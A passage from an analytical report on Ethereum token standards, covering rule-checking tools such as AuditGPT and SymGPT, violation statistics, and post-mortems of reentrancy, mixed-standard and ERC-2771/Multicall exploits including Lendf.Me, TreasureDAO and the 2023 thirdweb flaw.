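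One team in the thread also reports an actual malfunction. The team used two naming conventions for its agents, one with dots and one with hyphens, and its software treated the two forms of a name as the same. The team's system filed emails under the wrong agent, and some agents disappeared from its dashboard. The team doesn't mention any theft.

### The number of pairs

Reviewers can't check every combination of this kind. About 64 of the 213 NFT proposals that Qi and colleagues collected are final, and the number of pairs among them is

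64 × 63 ÷ 2 = 2,016

A single reviewer who spent one working day on each pair would need about eight years to review them all. There are also 41,664 groups of three, and the next standard to become final will add 64 more pairs.

Most of these pairs probably never appear together in one contract, and many that do will be harmless, so 2,016 overstates how many are worth checking. But the count also leaves out the agent arrangements above, because ERC-6551 wasn't final when Qi and colleagues made their collection and ERC-8004 was still a draft a year later. It also excludes general-purpose components from outside the NFT standards, like those behind the thirdweb flaw of 2023, and marketplaces, even though Bob lost his 10 ETH because of how a marketplace and an account interacted.

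## How far deployed token contracts follow the standards

Researchers have checked deployed token contracts with tools that look for known kinds of defect and with tools that compare the code with the rules in the standard.

NFTGuard, a detector from 2023, looks for five defects, including reentrancy and unlimited minting, that its developers drew from programmers' posts and audit reports. It uses symbolic execution, which treats a program's inputs as unknowns and checks whether any values would make the program misbehave. *NATLM* (2025) describes a later detector that adds a language model and covers four of the same defects. In a test on 8,672 NFT contracts, about 88% of the later detector's warnings were correct, and it found about 90% of the defects.

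A contract can have one of these defects, such as unlimited minting, and still conform to ERC-721. It can also pass a check for defects but break the standard. Xia, He and colleagues (2025), in *SymGPT*, ran NFTGuard on 40 contracts in which they had found 159 violations of token standards, and it flagged none of them. This was hardly a fair test, since 30 of the contracts were ERC-20 tokens and NFTGuard is meant for NFTs.

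### Checking code against the rules

Xia and several of the same colleagues have built two tools that compare contracts with the standards' text. *AuditGPT* (Xia, Shao and colleagues, 2024) presents the earlier tool and identifies 222 rules in ERC-20, ERC-721, ERC-1155 and ERC-3525, the last of which is a standard for tokens that are unique but also carry a quantity. AuditGPT gives a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, one rule and one function at a time and asks whether the function obeys the rule.

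SymGPT relies less on a language model. GPT-5 reads only the standard and translates each rule into a small formal language. Conventional software then combines the translated rule with the contract's code, and a solver searches for inputs that would break the rule. It might find that a caller without approval can still complete a transfer.

This division of labour greatly reduces false alarms. When Xia and colleagues asked GPT-5 to judge the 40 contracts directly, it found 152 of the 159 violations but also raised 266 false alarms. SymGPT found 157 violations and raised one false alarm. Using the older GPT-4 inside SymGPT gave the same results. GPT-4 did far worse without such help in *SC Bench A Large Scale Dataset for Smart Contract Auditing*. It found 0.9% of violations when given only the contracts and rules, and 22.9% when the researchers pointed it to the right rule and the right lines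 of code. The researchers had inserted most of those violations themselves, though, and programmers had made only 139.

The two tools produced these results on randomly sampled contracts:

| | AuditGPT | SymGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 222, from four standards | 132, from three standards |
| Contracts checked | 200 | 4,000 |
| Confirmed violations | 279 | 5,783 |
| High-impact violations | 4 | 1,375 |
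| False alarms | 15 (5% of reports) | 122 (2% of reports) |

"High-impact" means that breaking the rule could let someone steal tokens or falsify balances, or could permanently destroy tokens, whether or not any of this has happened. The researchers confirmed the violations by reading the code, without attacking running copies of the contracts.

AuditGPT's main reported result is 418 violations, including 139 from a separate set of 30 contracts. Xia and colleagues chose those contracts partly because human auditors had already found violations in them, so they can't be used to estimate how common violations are. Neither count is comparable with the 18% of contracts that Li and Long found in violation in 2018, because a single contract can break many rules.

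### What the samples miss

Both tools need a contract's source code, which many developers don't publish. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *NFTBench*, found verified source code for only 200 of 445 contracts that claimed to support ERC-721. If developers with something to hide are less likely to publish their code, violations are more common than these studies suggest.

SymGPT may also miss more violations than its test results suggest. Xia and colleagues checked for misses by reading the 50 contracts in which the tool had found the most violations. They counted 254 violations, all of which SymGPT had found. But a contract that SymGPT had wrongly passed would be unlikely to be among those 50.

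The tool also skips the 24 rules about what a function must return, which are hard to express in its formal language. It discards any rule that every contract under a standard seems to break. This is a sensible guard against false rules generated by the language model, and it removed six of them, but it would also remove a real rule that every contract breaks.

### One pattern behind most of the serious findings

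Of the 1,375 high-impact violations SymGPT found, 1,266 (92%) follow the same pattern in ERC-20's `transferFrom`. An owner gives a spender an allowance, and the function should check that the allowance covers the amount being moved. In these contracts, the function instead checks whether the allowance equals the largest number Ethereum can store in one slot, and doesn't reduce it afterwards. Xia and colleagues call this a backdoor through which one address can drain another's tokens.

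That seems too strong. The number in question is

2²⁵⁶ − 1 ≈ 1.16 × 10⁷⁷

which is far more than the supply of any normal token. An owner who grants this allowance has already permitted the spender to take everything, and a contract that correctly subtracted each transfer would never use it up. For the pattern to enable theft, somebody would have to obtain the allowance without the owner's consent, perhaps because a dishonest developer wrote it into the contract. In that case, the usual check wouldn't stop the theft either.

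AuditGPT's results also raise doubts. The pattern accounts for 37 violations per 100 ERC-20 contracts in SymGPT's sample, yet AuditGPT found only one high-impact violation of any kind in its 100 ERC-20 contracts. The samples may come from different periods, or AuditGPT may not have counted the pattern as a violation. Excluding the pattern reduces SymGPT's count from 1,375 to 109, or 2.7 per 100 contracts. That rate is close to AuditGPT's 2 per 100 and is probably a better estimate of how often published token code contains a dangerous breach of the standard.

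The remaining 109 cases are more convincing. In 14 of them, an ERC-20 contract doesn't check the caller's permission properly, and in another 73, an ERC-20 contract may let people spend more tokens than they have. Another 18 are in ERC-721 contracts. The last four are all in one ERC-1155 contract, which checks neither the caller's permission nor whether the recipient can handle the tokens.

One of the ERC-721 cases is a ticketing contract. Its developers wanted tickets to change hands only through an outside platform, so they rewrote `transferFrom` to refuse transfers by owners. ERC-721 allows such restrictions but still requires the function to check that the caller is authorized. The rewritten function never checks that the caller is the platform, so anyone can take a ticket that its owner has marked for sale.

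These figures don't support the idea that more complex standards are riskier. Leaving out the allowance pattern, SymGPT found 2.6 high-impact violations per 100 ERC-20 contracts, 3.6 per 100 ERC-721 contracts, and four across 100 ERC-1155 contracts, all in a single contract. The ERC-1155 sample is too small to settle the matter. There is even less evidence on extensions. Xia and colleagues found no contracts for the rental standard ERC-4907 on the two blockchain explorers they searched, so they took ten from GitHub. Only one broke a rule, by failing to check that the token being rented out exists.

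Changes to the Solidity compiler have prevented some dangerous errors without any change to the standards. Before version 0.8.0, subtracting too much from a balance could wrap around to an enormous number, so programmers had to check the balance themselves. Missing checks caused 11 of the 21 high-impact violations in the 30 contracts audited with AuditGPT. Newer versions abort such subtractions automatically. The 73 balance violations in SymGPT's sample remain because developers switched this protection off or wrote a code path that doesn't reduce the sender's balance.

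### Tokens that return nothing

ERC-20 specifies that `transfer`, `transferFrom` and `approve` return true or false. The best-known exception is USDT, whose transfer functions return nothing. SymGPT found 32 functions with a missing or wrongly typed return value in the 4,000 contracts it checked, and AuditGPT found nine in 200, so new contracts seldom have this fault. But USDT is worth more than a billion dollars, so developers of exchanges and lending services can't simply refuse to support it.

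A caller that ignores a transfer's return value can also record a payment that never happened, because some tokens return false instead of aborting when a transfer fails. ERC-20 forbids callers to assume success, but AuditGPT found three violations of this rule.

Wrapper libraries such as OpenZeppelin's SafeERC20 handle both problems. If a token returns nothing and the call didn't abort, the wrapper treats the transfer as successful. If the token returns false, the wrapper aborts. This works well, but callers have to know that they need the wrapper. Wrappers also give developers of new tokens less reason to follow the standard.

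### Sorting the violations by cause

Xia and colleagues classify violations by impact, but their breakdown also lets readers sort them roughly by cause. One cause is an ordinary bug, meaning code that would be wrong even if no standard existed, such as a transfer function that lets strangers take tokens.

| Cause | Violations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Text that is open to two readings | 1,266 at most | 22% |
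| Clear text that developers didn't follow | 4,408 | 76% |
| Ordinary bugs | 109 | 2% |

Every violation in the first row follows the allowance pattern. Under ERC-20, `transferFrom` SHOULD abort unless the owner has "deliberately authorized the sender of the message via some mechanism". Xia and colleagues found this wording so obscure that they gave AuditGPT a worked example to explain it. A developer could reasonably argue that an owner who grants an unlimited allowance has deliberately authorised the spender. Unclear wording can therefore explain at most about a fifth of the violations, and these may well be harmless.

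Most violations in the second row concern transfers of zero tokens. ERC-20 requires contracts to treat them like any other transfer, but SymGPT found 3,611 cases in which a function rejects them. If each contract can break this rule only twice, once in `transfer` and once in `transferFrom`, at least 1,806 of the 3,400 ERC-20 contracts break it, more than half. Because the rule is clear, developers probably copied the mistake from one another, as Entriken complained they do, rather than each making it independently. A program that pays out shares of such a token to a list of holders could abort because one share rounds down to zero.

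Another 688 violations in this row concern the event log, and nearly all of those are missing declarations. The other 109 are missing functions, wrong return values and failures to reject invalid inputs. (The equal number of ordinary bugs is a coincidence.)

Experts misread the standards as well. A human auditing service examined 32 of the contracts and raised 12 false alarms. Ten arose because the auditors thought ERC-20 requires `transferFrom` to check the owner's balance, but it requires that check only for `transfer`. A competing testing tool, ERCx, raised 23 false alarms, six because its developers had misinterpreted the rules. In these cases, people thought the standard was stricter than it is. Such mistakes waste effort but don't make a contract less safe, and a developer who wrongly believed in the balance rule would have written better code.

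Rule checkers only detect violations of written rules, so they can't measure the effect of what a standard leaves out. ERC-20, for example, has no recipient check, so tokens can get stuck even when a contract follows the standard. Xia and colleagues cite a loss of $10,000 from this cause in 2017 and millions of dollars since.

Differences that the standards permit between contracts can also cause errors in software that uses them. Wang and colleagues tested 15 language models on NFT tasks, some built from the code of deployed contracts. On the tasks built from deployed code, Gemma 4-31B completed 95% of 39 ordinary ownership and approval tasks but only 62% of 21 tasks involving transfer restrictions, which ERC-721 leaves to each developer. The two groups were small and differed in other ways, so the restrictions may not explain the whole gap.

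### How many incidents begin in a contract

Violations are much more common than reported attacks on contracts. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of NFT security, collected 142 separate incidents from 213 security reports and 18 academic papers published up to October 2023. They grouped them by where the problem occurred:

| Where the problem occurred | Incidents | Share | Largest category |
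|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 16 | 11% | Unsafe external calls and faulty logic (6 each) |
| Markets | 53 | 37% | Rug pulls (45) |
| Supporting services, such as websites and wallets | 73 | 51% | Phishing (52) |

Phishing and rug pulls, in which developers take buyers' money and abandon the project, make up 97 of the 142 incidents (68%). A clearer rule about transfers would have prevented few of these.

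Even the 16 contract incidents are a generous upper limit on the number that unclear standards could have caused. Three involved weak access control, one involved predictable random numbers, and six involved faulty logic, such as a missing or wrong condition. The other six, or 4% of all incidents, involved unsafe external calls. These are the most closely connected to the standards, because some of them are reentrancy attacks through the callback that ERC-721 uses to check recipients. The text requiring this callback is quite clear, so the problem is the requirement itself and how developers wrote the code around it.

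These are shares of incidents, not of money lost, so one large contract theft could account for more losses than many phishing cases combined. Ma and colleagues also include incidents that could have caused a loss but didn't, and they rely heavily on what a few security companies chose to report.

Their grouping of incidents by where the attack happened may also hide a standard's contribution. If an attacker uses a fake website to persuade an owner to call `setApprovalForAll`, the incident counts as phishing, even though the standard makes that approval so broad.

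## Token thefts caused by callbacks and mixed interfaces

ERC-721 and ERC-1155 check recipients with a callback, which keeps tokens from getting stuck but also runs code that the recipient's developer wrote. That code can call back into the contract that made the callback, and the result of this reentrancy depends on how many of its records that contract has already updated.

Frangella, in *Hackers Steal $25 Million in Hours and Then Return the Funds*, illustrates the problem using a bank that calculates a customer's new balance, collects the deposit and then records the balance. Suppose a customer who already has 1,000 coins there deposits one more. The bank calculates a balance of 1,001. If the customer can withdraw their 1,000 coins while the bank is collecting the new one, the bank will still record a balance of 1,001, although it holds only one of the customer's coins.

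One standard repair is for the bank to record the new balance before it collects the coin. Developers call this order "checks-effects-interactions" because contact with outside code comes last. The other is for the bank to set a lock when a deposit begins and refuse withdrawals until the deposit ends.

### Uniswap and Lendf.Me, April 2020

ERC-777 is a fungible token standard designed to improve on ERC-20, partly because tokens sent to a contract under ERC-20 can get stuck. It adds two callbacks, called hooks. One notifies the recipient, and the other notifies the sender, who can use it to block a withdrawal.

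A token can offer ERC-20's functions alongside ERC-777's. ERC-777 requires such a token to call any registered hooks even when somebody uses ERC-20's `transferFrom`, and to call the sender's hook before the balances change. A developer who followed the usual safe order, updating the balances before calling any hooks, would therefore violate ERC-777.

imBTC was an ERC-777 token that represented bitcoin. On 18 April 2020, an attacker used its sender's hook against the imBTC pool on Uniswap, an exchange where people trade against a shared reserve instead of with each other. Leaving out fees, Uniswap sets its prices by this rule:

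ETH in the pool × tokens in the pool = constant

If a pool holds 100 ETH and 100 tokens, someone who sells it 100 tokens gets 50 ETH, because 50 × 200 = 100 × 100. The next seller gets a worse price. The hook let the attacker start a second trade before the imBTC from the first had arrived, so the pool paid too much. It lost about 1,278 ETH, according to an analysis by the security company PeckShield that BlockTempo published. DeFi Rate's *imBTC Uniswap Pool Drained For ~$300k In ETH* puts the loss at about $300,000.

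The next day, an attacker used the same hook against Lendf.Me, a lending service whose deposit function worked like Frangella's bank. The attacker built a false record of imBTC collateral and borrowed nearly all of the service's other assets against it, worth about $24.6 million by Frangella's count. The attack took about two and a half hours, and Lendf.Me's operators paused the contract about an hour and a half after it ended. Quantstamp's *How the dForce hacker used reentrancy to steal 25 million* reports that a trading service gave the Singapore authorities the attacker's IP address, and that the attacker then returned nearly all the money.

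Both services were written on the assumption that nothing else could happen while `transferFrom` was running. Lendf.Me inherited this assumption from Compound, an older lending service whose code it copied with slight changes. Frangella notes that the assumption holds for the vast majority of legitimate tokens, but it became false for Lendf.Me when the service accepted imBTC.

ConsenSys Diligence's *Uniswap audit* (2019), published a year before the thefts, described the flaw, recommended a lock, and warned that adding ERC-777 tokens was unsafe. In July 2019, OpenZeppelin published a working demonstration. After the Uniswap theft, imBTC's issuer, Tokenlon, suspended transfers of the token but resumed them the same day, after its partners confirmed that it could, according to SiliconANGLE (2020). The attack on Lendf.Me came the following morning, Singapore time.

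Uniswap's developers couldn't have acted on the warning in version 1, because its contracts can't be updated, so they dealt with the problem in version 2. Lendf.Me had less of an excuse, and its chief executive, Mindao Yang, accepted the blame, according to The Block's *Ethereum's ERC777 token standard faces scrutiny after $25M Open Finance exploits* (2020). In the same article, Leighton Cusack, who ran another service that used an ERC-777 token, said that an auditor would notice such a flaw first.

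Tokenlon said that it knew of no vulnerability in ERC-777 and blamed the combination. By that account, the thefts were composition failures, like the 2023 thirdweb flaw, but the standards were also partly to blame. ERC-20 doesn't specify whether `transferFrom` may call outside code, and ConsenSys Diligence considered a token that does so "completely compatible with the ERC20 standard". ERC-777's developers then claimed backward compatibility with ERC-20, which was true of the functions' names and inputs but not of what could happen during a call. Users could hardly tell the two kinds of token apart, because the blockchain explorer Etherscan labelled both as ERC-20.

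OpenZeppelin later removed ERC-777 from its library, in version 5.0 of October 2023. In the thread *Can sombody explain why ERC777 was removed?*, DaveAppleton objected that careless use of the safe transfers in ERC-721 and ERC-1155 is dangerous too. A reply rightly points out that those standards put the callback in functions that callers know will make one, whereas ERC-777 makes it when the caller "thinks its performing a simple ERC-20 call". Ethereum's documentation page, *ERC-777 Token Standard*, now recommends ERC-20 instead and remains online only as an archive.

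### Callbacks in NFT contracts

DaveAppleton's objection still has some force, because NFT contracts did suffer the same kind of attack.

HypeBears, an NFT collection, limited how many tokens each account could mint, but an attacker got around the limit on 3 February 2022. The collection's contract minted each token with OpenZeppelin's `_safeMint`, which calls the recipient contract, and recorded that the account had minted only after that call. During the call, the recipient could mint again as if for the first time. Recording the mint before the call would have prevented the attack. BlockSec's *When “SafeMint” Becomes Unsafe* (2022) gives no figure for the loss.

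ERC-721 leaves minting to developers, so it didn't require this callback during minting. The library added it. Many developers filled the gap in the same way and so shared the same hazard, which counts against the claim that undefined behaviour leads to incompatible code. samczsun's *The Dangers of Surprising Code* had described the hazard in August 2021, using a collection in which a buyer could obtain 39 tokens despite a limit of 20. The HypeBears developers therefore seem to have missed a published warning, though the word "safe" in the function's name wouldn't have encouraged them to look for one.

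Revest Finance, which let people lock up assets and trade the claims to them as ERC-1155 tokens, lost about $2 million on 27 March 2022. Its contract numbered each new series of tokens from a counter but increased the counter only after minting, which triggers a callback to the recipient. During that callback, an attacker could open another deposit under the same number and overwrite the recorded value of worthless tokens. BlockSec's *Revest Finance Vulnerabilities* (2022) recommended increasing the counter first and rejecting a repeated number.

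BlockSec called the code "completely in line with the classic re-entrancy pattern". Revest's Montgomery took a different view in The Record's *$2 million stolen from DeFi protocol Revest Finance*, calling the attack "highly sophisticated" and saying that an outside audit and several peer reviews had missed the flaw. BlockSec's description of the code supports its judgement. But if Montgomery is right about the reviews, Cusack was too optimistic about what auditors notice.

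While studying the theft, BlockSec found a second flaw in Revest's code that could have caused equally large losses without a callback. Revest couldn't simply replace the faulty contracts because it would have had to migrate the records they held, so it deployed a reduced version of the main contract with the riskier functions disabled. Zellic audited the project that April and found no critical problems, but noted that the project's nature created frequent opportunities for reentrancy.

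Omni, a service that lent money against NFTs, lost about 1,300 ETH ($1.43 million) on 10 July 2022. When a borrower withdrew an NFT, Omni's code sent it back before checking whether the borrower still owed anything. Ma and colleagues explain that the recipient could use the callback to enter a different function, which marked the account as having no loan. The check then found no debt. A lock on withdrawals alone wouldn't have stopped this, because the attacker never re-entered the withdrawal function. The lock has to cover every function that changes the same records. Ajiboye reports in *OMNI Protocol Loses $1.43 Million Worth of Testing Funds in Reentrancy Attack* that Omni suspended the service for a review and said it had lost only its own testing funds.

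Ambiguous wording is hard to blame for the Revest and Omni thefts, because the standards clearly require the callback and developers knew how to order such code safely long before 2022. RareSkills considers reentrancy not a concern in a contract with proper defences. But the standards leave those defences to each developer who uses a safe function, and a contract without them can still conform.

A more recent theft involved an extension. BitcoinReserveOffering, a contract that exchanges ERC-3525 tokens for ordinary ERC-20 ones, lost about $2.7 million on 5 March 2026, as BlockSec's *Weekly Web3 Security Incident Roundup* (2026) reports. An ERC-3525 token carries a quantity, so a user can deposit part of one or all of it. Depositing a whole token used the safe transfer that ERC-3525 takes over from ERC-721, which triggered the callback. The contract's callback function issued the user's ERC-20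 tokens, and the deposit function then issued them again. Starting with 135 tokens, the attacker doubled the holding 22 times:

135 × 2²² ≈ 566 million

This is close to the 568 million that BlockSec reports. The attacker exchanged the excess for about 38 bitcoin-backed tokens.

ohmygod, in *The Solv Protocol Double-Mint Autopsy*, blames a "hidden" callback and calls the attack reentrancy. But the contract contained a function written to handle that callback, so at least one of its developers must have known about it. The callback also ran the contract's own code, not the attacker's. BlockSec's label, flawed business logic, fits better. Still, stacking the standards did make the mistake easier, because the inherited way of moving a token triggered a callback that a developer thinking only about quantities could overlook. The repair is to issue tokens in only one of the two places.

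### One function with two meanings

Programs can also go wrong by treating one token standard as another. ERC-20 and ERC-721 make this easy because their `transferFrom` functions share a selector:

| Standard | Function | Meaning of the last number |
|---|---|---|
| ERC-20 | `transferFrom(from, to, value)` | How many units to move |
| ERC-721 | `transferFrom(from, to, id)` | Which token to move |

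A transfer call whose last argument is 7 moves seven of the smallest units of an ERC-20 token, but moves token number 7 in an ERC-721 contract. Similarly, calling `approve` with 7 lets someone spend seven units under ERC-20 but take token number 7 under ERC-721.

Calling software has to establish which standard a contract follows before it makes the call. ERC-165 can help it recognise an ERC-721 contract, but ERC-20 doesn't require contracts to support ERC-165. ERC-777 names its transfer functions `send` and `operatorSend` to avoid confusion between the standards, but it also allows the same token to offer ERC-20's `transferFrom`.

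On 7 March 2026, a token project called MoltEVM lost about $127,000 because its minting function accepted any contract that returned "true" from a function named `initialized`. The developers had meant to admit only contracts that their own system had created, but an attacker could write a contract that returned the same answer. BlockSec recommends an explicit list of permitted callers instead. MoltEVM designed this check itself, but a marketplace that relied on ERC-165 to identify trustworthy contracts would make the same mistake.

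### TreasureDAO's missing quantity check

The best-known theft involving mixed NFT standards had a different cause from the shared `transferFrom`. TreasureDAO ran a marketplace on Arbitrum, a network that works with Ethereum, and sold both ERC-721 and ERC-1155 tokens through one purchase function. The buyer specified a quantity, and the function calculated:

total price = price per item × quantity

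Multiplying the price by the quantity makes sense for ERC-1155, where a buyer may want five identical swords. If the buyer sets the quantity to zero, the total is zero and no swords are transferred. But an ERC-721 transfer has no quantity, so the marketplace charged nothing and still transferred the NFT.

On 3 March 2022, someone took more than 100 NFTs in this way, according to Beosin (2022). PeckShield blamed a bug in telling the two standards apart, in a post reproduced by CryptoPotato. The operators paused the marketplace, and Rekt's *Treasure DAO* quotes a one-line fix that rejects purchases with a quantity of zero. A co-founder promised to cover the losses, but almost all the NFTs were returned within hours.

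Most reports put the theft at $1.4 million, which probably overstates it. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Bug in Treasure NFT marketplace results in listings being sold for free*, that was the combined asking price of at least 17 NFTs from one collection, Smol Brains. One of the stolen NFTs had an asking price of $560,000. The cheapest Smol Brains on sale cost almost $10,000, so 17 at that price would come to about $170,000, though the rarer ones were surely worth more. The $170,000 also leaves out the NFTs stolen from other collections.

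Both standards were clear that ERC-1155 transfers include an amount and ERC-721 transfers don't. No standard governed the marketplace's purchase function, and the missing check was an ordinary bug. But the bug became dangerous only because the marketplace handled both kinds of token. In a marketplace limited to ERC-1155, buying zero tokens for zero payment would have been harmless, and one limited to ERC-721 would not have needed a quantity field.

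### Old listings and lasting approvals

In January 2022, some OpenSea users lost NFTs because of offers to sell that they thought they had withdrawn. Selling through OpenSea, then the largest NFT marketplace, required two permissions. The first was an approval in the NFT contract. OpenSea created a proxy contract for each seller, and the seller approved it to transfer all their tokens in a collection (Yang, Chen and Zheng, 2023, *Definition and Detection of Defects in NFT Smart Contracts*). Sellers therefore didn't have to pay for a new approval with each listing. The second permission was the listing itself, a signed message in which the seller agreed to a price.

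Signing a listing was free, but cancelling it took a paid transaction. To avoid the fee, some owners moved the NFT to another wallet, which made the listing disappear from OpenSea's website. But the signed message and the approval were still valid. If the owner later moved the NFT back, anyone who had kept the old listing could buy it at the old price, which might be a small fraction of the current value.

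*How a bug allowed users to turn $1800 to $196,000* (2022), a post on a University of Calgary course blog, shows in its title how large the gap could be. According to a comment beneath it, OpenSea was reimbursing those affected, and someone had reported the problem as early as 1 January. This is weak evidence for the sums and dates, but it is clear enough that the problem arose because owners assumed that a listing they could no longer see could no longer be used.

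ERC-721 contributed less to these losses than the breadth of its approvals might suggest. The standard states that an operator's approval lasts until the owner revokes it, and it was OpenSea that defined the listings and decided when to display them. The type of approval still mattered, because an approval for only the listed token would have ended when the owner moved it, making the old listing unusable, whereas the blanket approval remained in force. The standard's designers could have added an expiry date or a maximum number of uses, but this would have made blanket approvals less convenient, and convenience was what made them attractive. OpenSea could have limited the damage without any change to ERC-721 by making every listing expire soon after it was created and continuing to show old listings until they expired.

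Lasting approvals also make other bugs worse. In the V4 Router case of 3 March 2026, users lost about $42,000 of tokens that they had approved a trading contract to spend. The contract was supposed to check that the payer was the person making the call, but it looked for the payer's address at a fixed position in the data. Ethereum's encoding rules allow more than one valid layout, so an attacker could put the victim's address elsewhere and pass the check. Decoding the data properly fixes the bug. This is one of the few cases in which a standard's flexibility led directly to a theft, although the rules clearly allowed the layout to vary and the developer had wrongly assumed it was fixed.

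Owners can lose tokens by approving the wrong contract, even if the one they meant to approve was carefully written. In April 2026, BlockSec reported a loss of $517,000 after a user mistakenly approved a contract that let anyone make arbitrary calls through it.

### Flaws that never became thefts

Incident reports cover failures, so they can't show how often developers handle a callback, a second standard or an approval correctly. They also leave out flaws that someone fixed before an attack. In an audit of WOOFi Stake, Zellic found an ERC-1155 callback that could have let a user mint a reward more than once, much as in the HypeBears attack. Dedaub's *Uniswap Reentrancy Vulnerability Disclosure* describes a callback flaw in a newer Uniswap contract. Uniswap paid a bounty for the finding and rated the possible impact as high but the likelihood as low, partly because it regarded sending NFTs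 directly to an untrusted recipient as user error.

NFTGuard, a tool built by Yang and colleagues, flagged at least one defect in 1,331 of the 16,527 NFT contracts it scanned, but a flagged contract is not necessarily one that anybody could profitably attack. In 2019, ConsenSys Diligence searched the tokens traded on Uniswap for outside calls inside `transferFrom`. Some tokens made such calls, but none of them had a pool that was both worth robbing and open to attack by an arbitrary user. A year later, the imBTC pool met both conditions, although Uniswap's code had not changed.

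The sums in these cases are also small compared with recent losses from other causes. Quantstamp counted $255.4 million lost across 46 cryptocurrency incidents in August 2026. Price manipulation accounted for 53% of that, while losses in June and July came largely from stolen keys.

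## The 2023 thirdweb flaw: two sound components that failed together

Thirdweb offers ready-made token contracts that customers can deploy without writing code. On 20 November 2023, the company learned that in many of these contracts an attacker could impersonate other users and, in some cases, the administrator. The contracts had inherited two features from shared library code. ERC-2771 lets a third party pay a user's transaction fee, and Multicall combines several calls into one. Each works properly alone, but a contract with both could identify the wrong caller.

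### How the contracts identified a caller

Ethereum gives every contract the address of its immediate caller, which nobody can forge. But a user with no ETH can't pay the fee for making a call. *ERC-2771* (Sandford, Siri and colleagues, 2020) proposed letting a third party pay it. The user signs a request, the third party submits it, and a contract called a forwarder checks the signature and passes the request on. The immediate caller is then the forwarder, so *ERC-2771* requires the forwarder to add the user's 20-byte address to the end of the data it sends.

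The receiving contract checks whether its immediate caller is a forwarder it trusts. If so, it takes the last 20 bytes of the data as the real caller's address. Otherwise it uses the immediate caller's address as usual.

Multicall saves on fees by letting a user send a contract a list of calls in one transaction. *Single-contract Multi-delegatecall* (John, 2023), a proposal to standardise it, gives the example of someone who wants to transfer several NFTs and would otherwise pay a fixed charge for each transaction. The contract runs the calls on itself one after another, using `delegatecall`, an instruction that keeps the original immediate caller, so that every call in the batch still counts as the user's.

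Each call in the batch has its own data, though, which comes from the user's list. When a batch arrives through a forwarder, the forwarder has added the user's address only once, at the end of the whole batch. The contract nevertheless looks for an address at the end of each call:

| Situation | Immediate caller | Who wrote the last 20 bytes | Whom the contract takes as the caller |
|---|---|---|---|
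| A user calls directly | The user | The user | The user, because it ignores those bytes |
| A forwarder passes on one call | The forwarder | The forwarder | The user whose signature the forwarder checked |
| A forwarder passes on a batch, and the contract runs a call from it | The forwarder | The user | Whoever's address the user put there |

ERC-2771 thus depends on the unstated assumption that if a trusted forwarder is the immediate caller, the forwarder also wrote the end of the data. Multicall preserves the immediate caller but replaces the data.

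Dedaub's *The Critical Thirdweb Vulnerability* compares the forwarder to a bank official who checks a customer's signature on an instruction to deliver the contents of a sealed box. The official opens the box and hands the cashier the paper inside, a withdrawal order in someone else's name. The cashier assumes the official checked the signature on the withdrawal order too.

According to OpenZeppelin, a contract was exposed only if it ran user-supplied calls on itself, read the caller's address from data that a trusted contract passed on, and had an active forwarder or a way to activate one. The damage depended on what the contract's functions allowed. If a transfer function relied on the wrong caller address, an attacker could take other people's tokens.

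A forwarder can safely batch calls by sending several signed requests together and adding the right address to each. OpenZeppelin suggested this as a replacement for Multicall.

*SoK: Root Causes of $1 Billion Loss in Smart Contract Real-World Attacks* (Rezaei, Eshghie and colleagues, 2025) classifies the case as "dangerous delegatecall". This label covers only half of the problem, because the usual danger of `delegatecall` is that a contract runs somebody else's code, and Multicall runs only the contract's own. A developer who followed the standard advice never to let users choose whose code to run could still have deployed this flaw.

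### An earlier warning

Developers had seen batching go wrong before. samczsun's *Two Rights Might Make A Wrong* describes a flaw found in August 2021 in an auction on MISO, a fundraising platform run by the exchange SushiSwap. The auction contract accepted bids in ETH and had inherited a batching function much like Multicall. A bidder could pay once and get credit for that payment in every call in a batch. The contract also refunded excess bids, so 109,000 ETH, then worth about $350 million, was at risk. The people running the sale closed the auction that afternoon, before anyone stole the money.

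Mudit reports in *A peek inside the MISO war room* that the platform had gone through three audits and a few independent reviews. samczsun concluded that "safe components can come together to make something unsafe" and knew of no simple coding rule that would prevent this.

Developers seem to have learned the narrow lesson about payments but missed the broader one. John's Multicall proposal warns that a careless implementation could count the same ETH more than once. It doesn't mention ERC-2771, although John is one of that standard's eleven listed authors. The final call for comments on the proposal ended on 10 November 2023, ten days before thirdweb learned of the flaw. In ERC-2771, Sandford and colleagues warn about dishonest forwarders, but the thirdweb flaw worked with an honest one.

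### From discovery to disclosure

External auditors found the flaw, according to Catenaa (2023), which summarises thirdweb's report. A notice on the Celo blockchain's forum, *Vulnerability found in an open-source smart contract library impacted ThirdWeb pre-built contracts*, gives the dates of thirdweb's first steps. SiliconANGLE's *Web3 firm Thirdweb discloses major vulnerability in common open-source NFT library* (2023) covers the announcement, and two OpenZeppelin employees, Estoup and Aisenson (2023), recount what followed.

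| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 November | Thirdweb learns of the flaw |
| 22 November | Thirdweb switches new deployments to corrected contracts |
| 1 December | Thirdweb tells Coinbase that some collections on its NFT marketplace are affected |
| 4 December | Thirdweb informs OpenZeppelin and announces the flaw publicly, without technical details |
| 6 December | OpenZeppelin begins privately alerting security staff at other blockchains |
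| 7 December | OpenZeppelin releases a library version in which the two components work together |
| 8 December | OpenZeppelin publishes a technical explanation |

The notice lists all versions of thirdweb's "Drop" and "Token" contracts for ERC-20, ERC-721 and ERC-1155, along with many of its airdrop contracts. Thirdweb's marketplace, staking and loyalty-card contracts were affected too. The flaw came from code that thirdweb had added to its contracts for all three standards, so a customer's contract could have it whichever standard they had chosen.

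Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of the affected contracts. Verichains' *Address Spoofing Attack* estimates more than 8,000. Catenaa reports that thirdweb's repair tool had secured over 9,800 contracts on 37 blockchains by mid-December. If thirdweb's figure is right, Verichains' is too low, and the total must exceed 9,800 because some owners never acted. Neither figure includes every contract in which other developers had combined the same components.

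### What attackers took

OpenZeppelin's disclosure lists six thefts. The largest took 84.59 ETH, another took 17,394 USDC (a token pegged to the dollar), and the other four took between 0.29 and 1.06 ETH each. Together they come to

84.59 + 1.06 + 0.73 + 0.36 + 0.29 = 87.03 ETH, plus 17,394 USDC

The largest was probably the attack on the TIME token, whose developers had used thirdweb's code. The token's contract wrongly identified the caller as a Uniswap pool and destroyed that pool's tokens, which distorted the pool's price. BlockSec's *ThirdWeb Incident* (2024) gives figures that imply a gain of 89 ETH, presumably before costs. The security company SlowMist, in an analysis published by Binance, values the profit at about $190,000. Estoup and Aisenson add that an automated trading bot acted before the original attacker. They call this lucky but don't report that the bot's operator returned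 the money.

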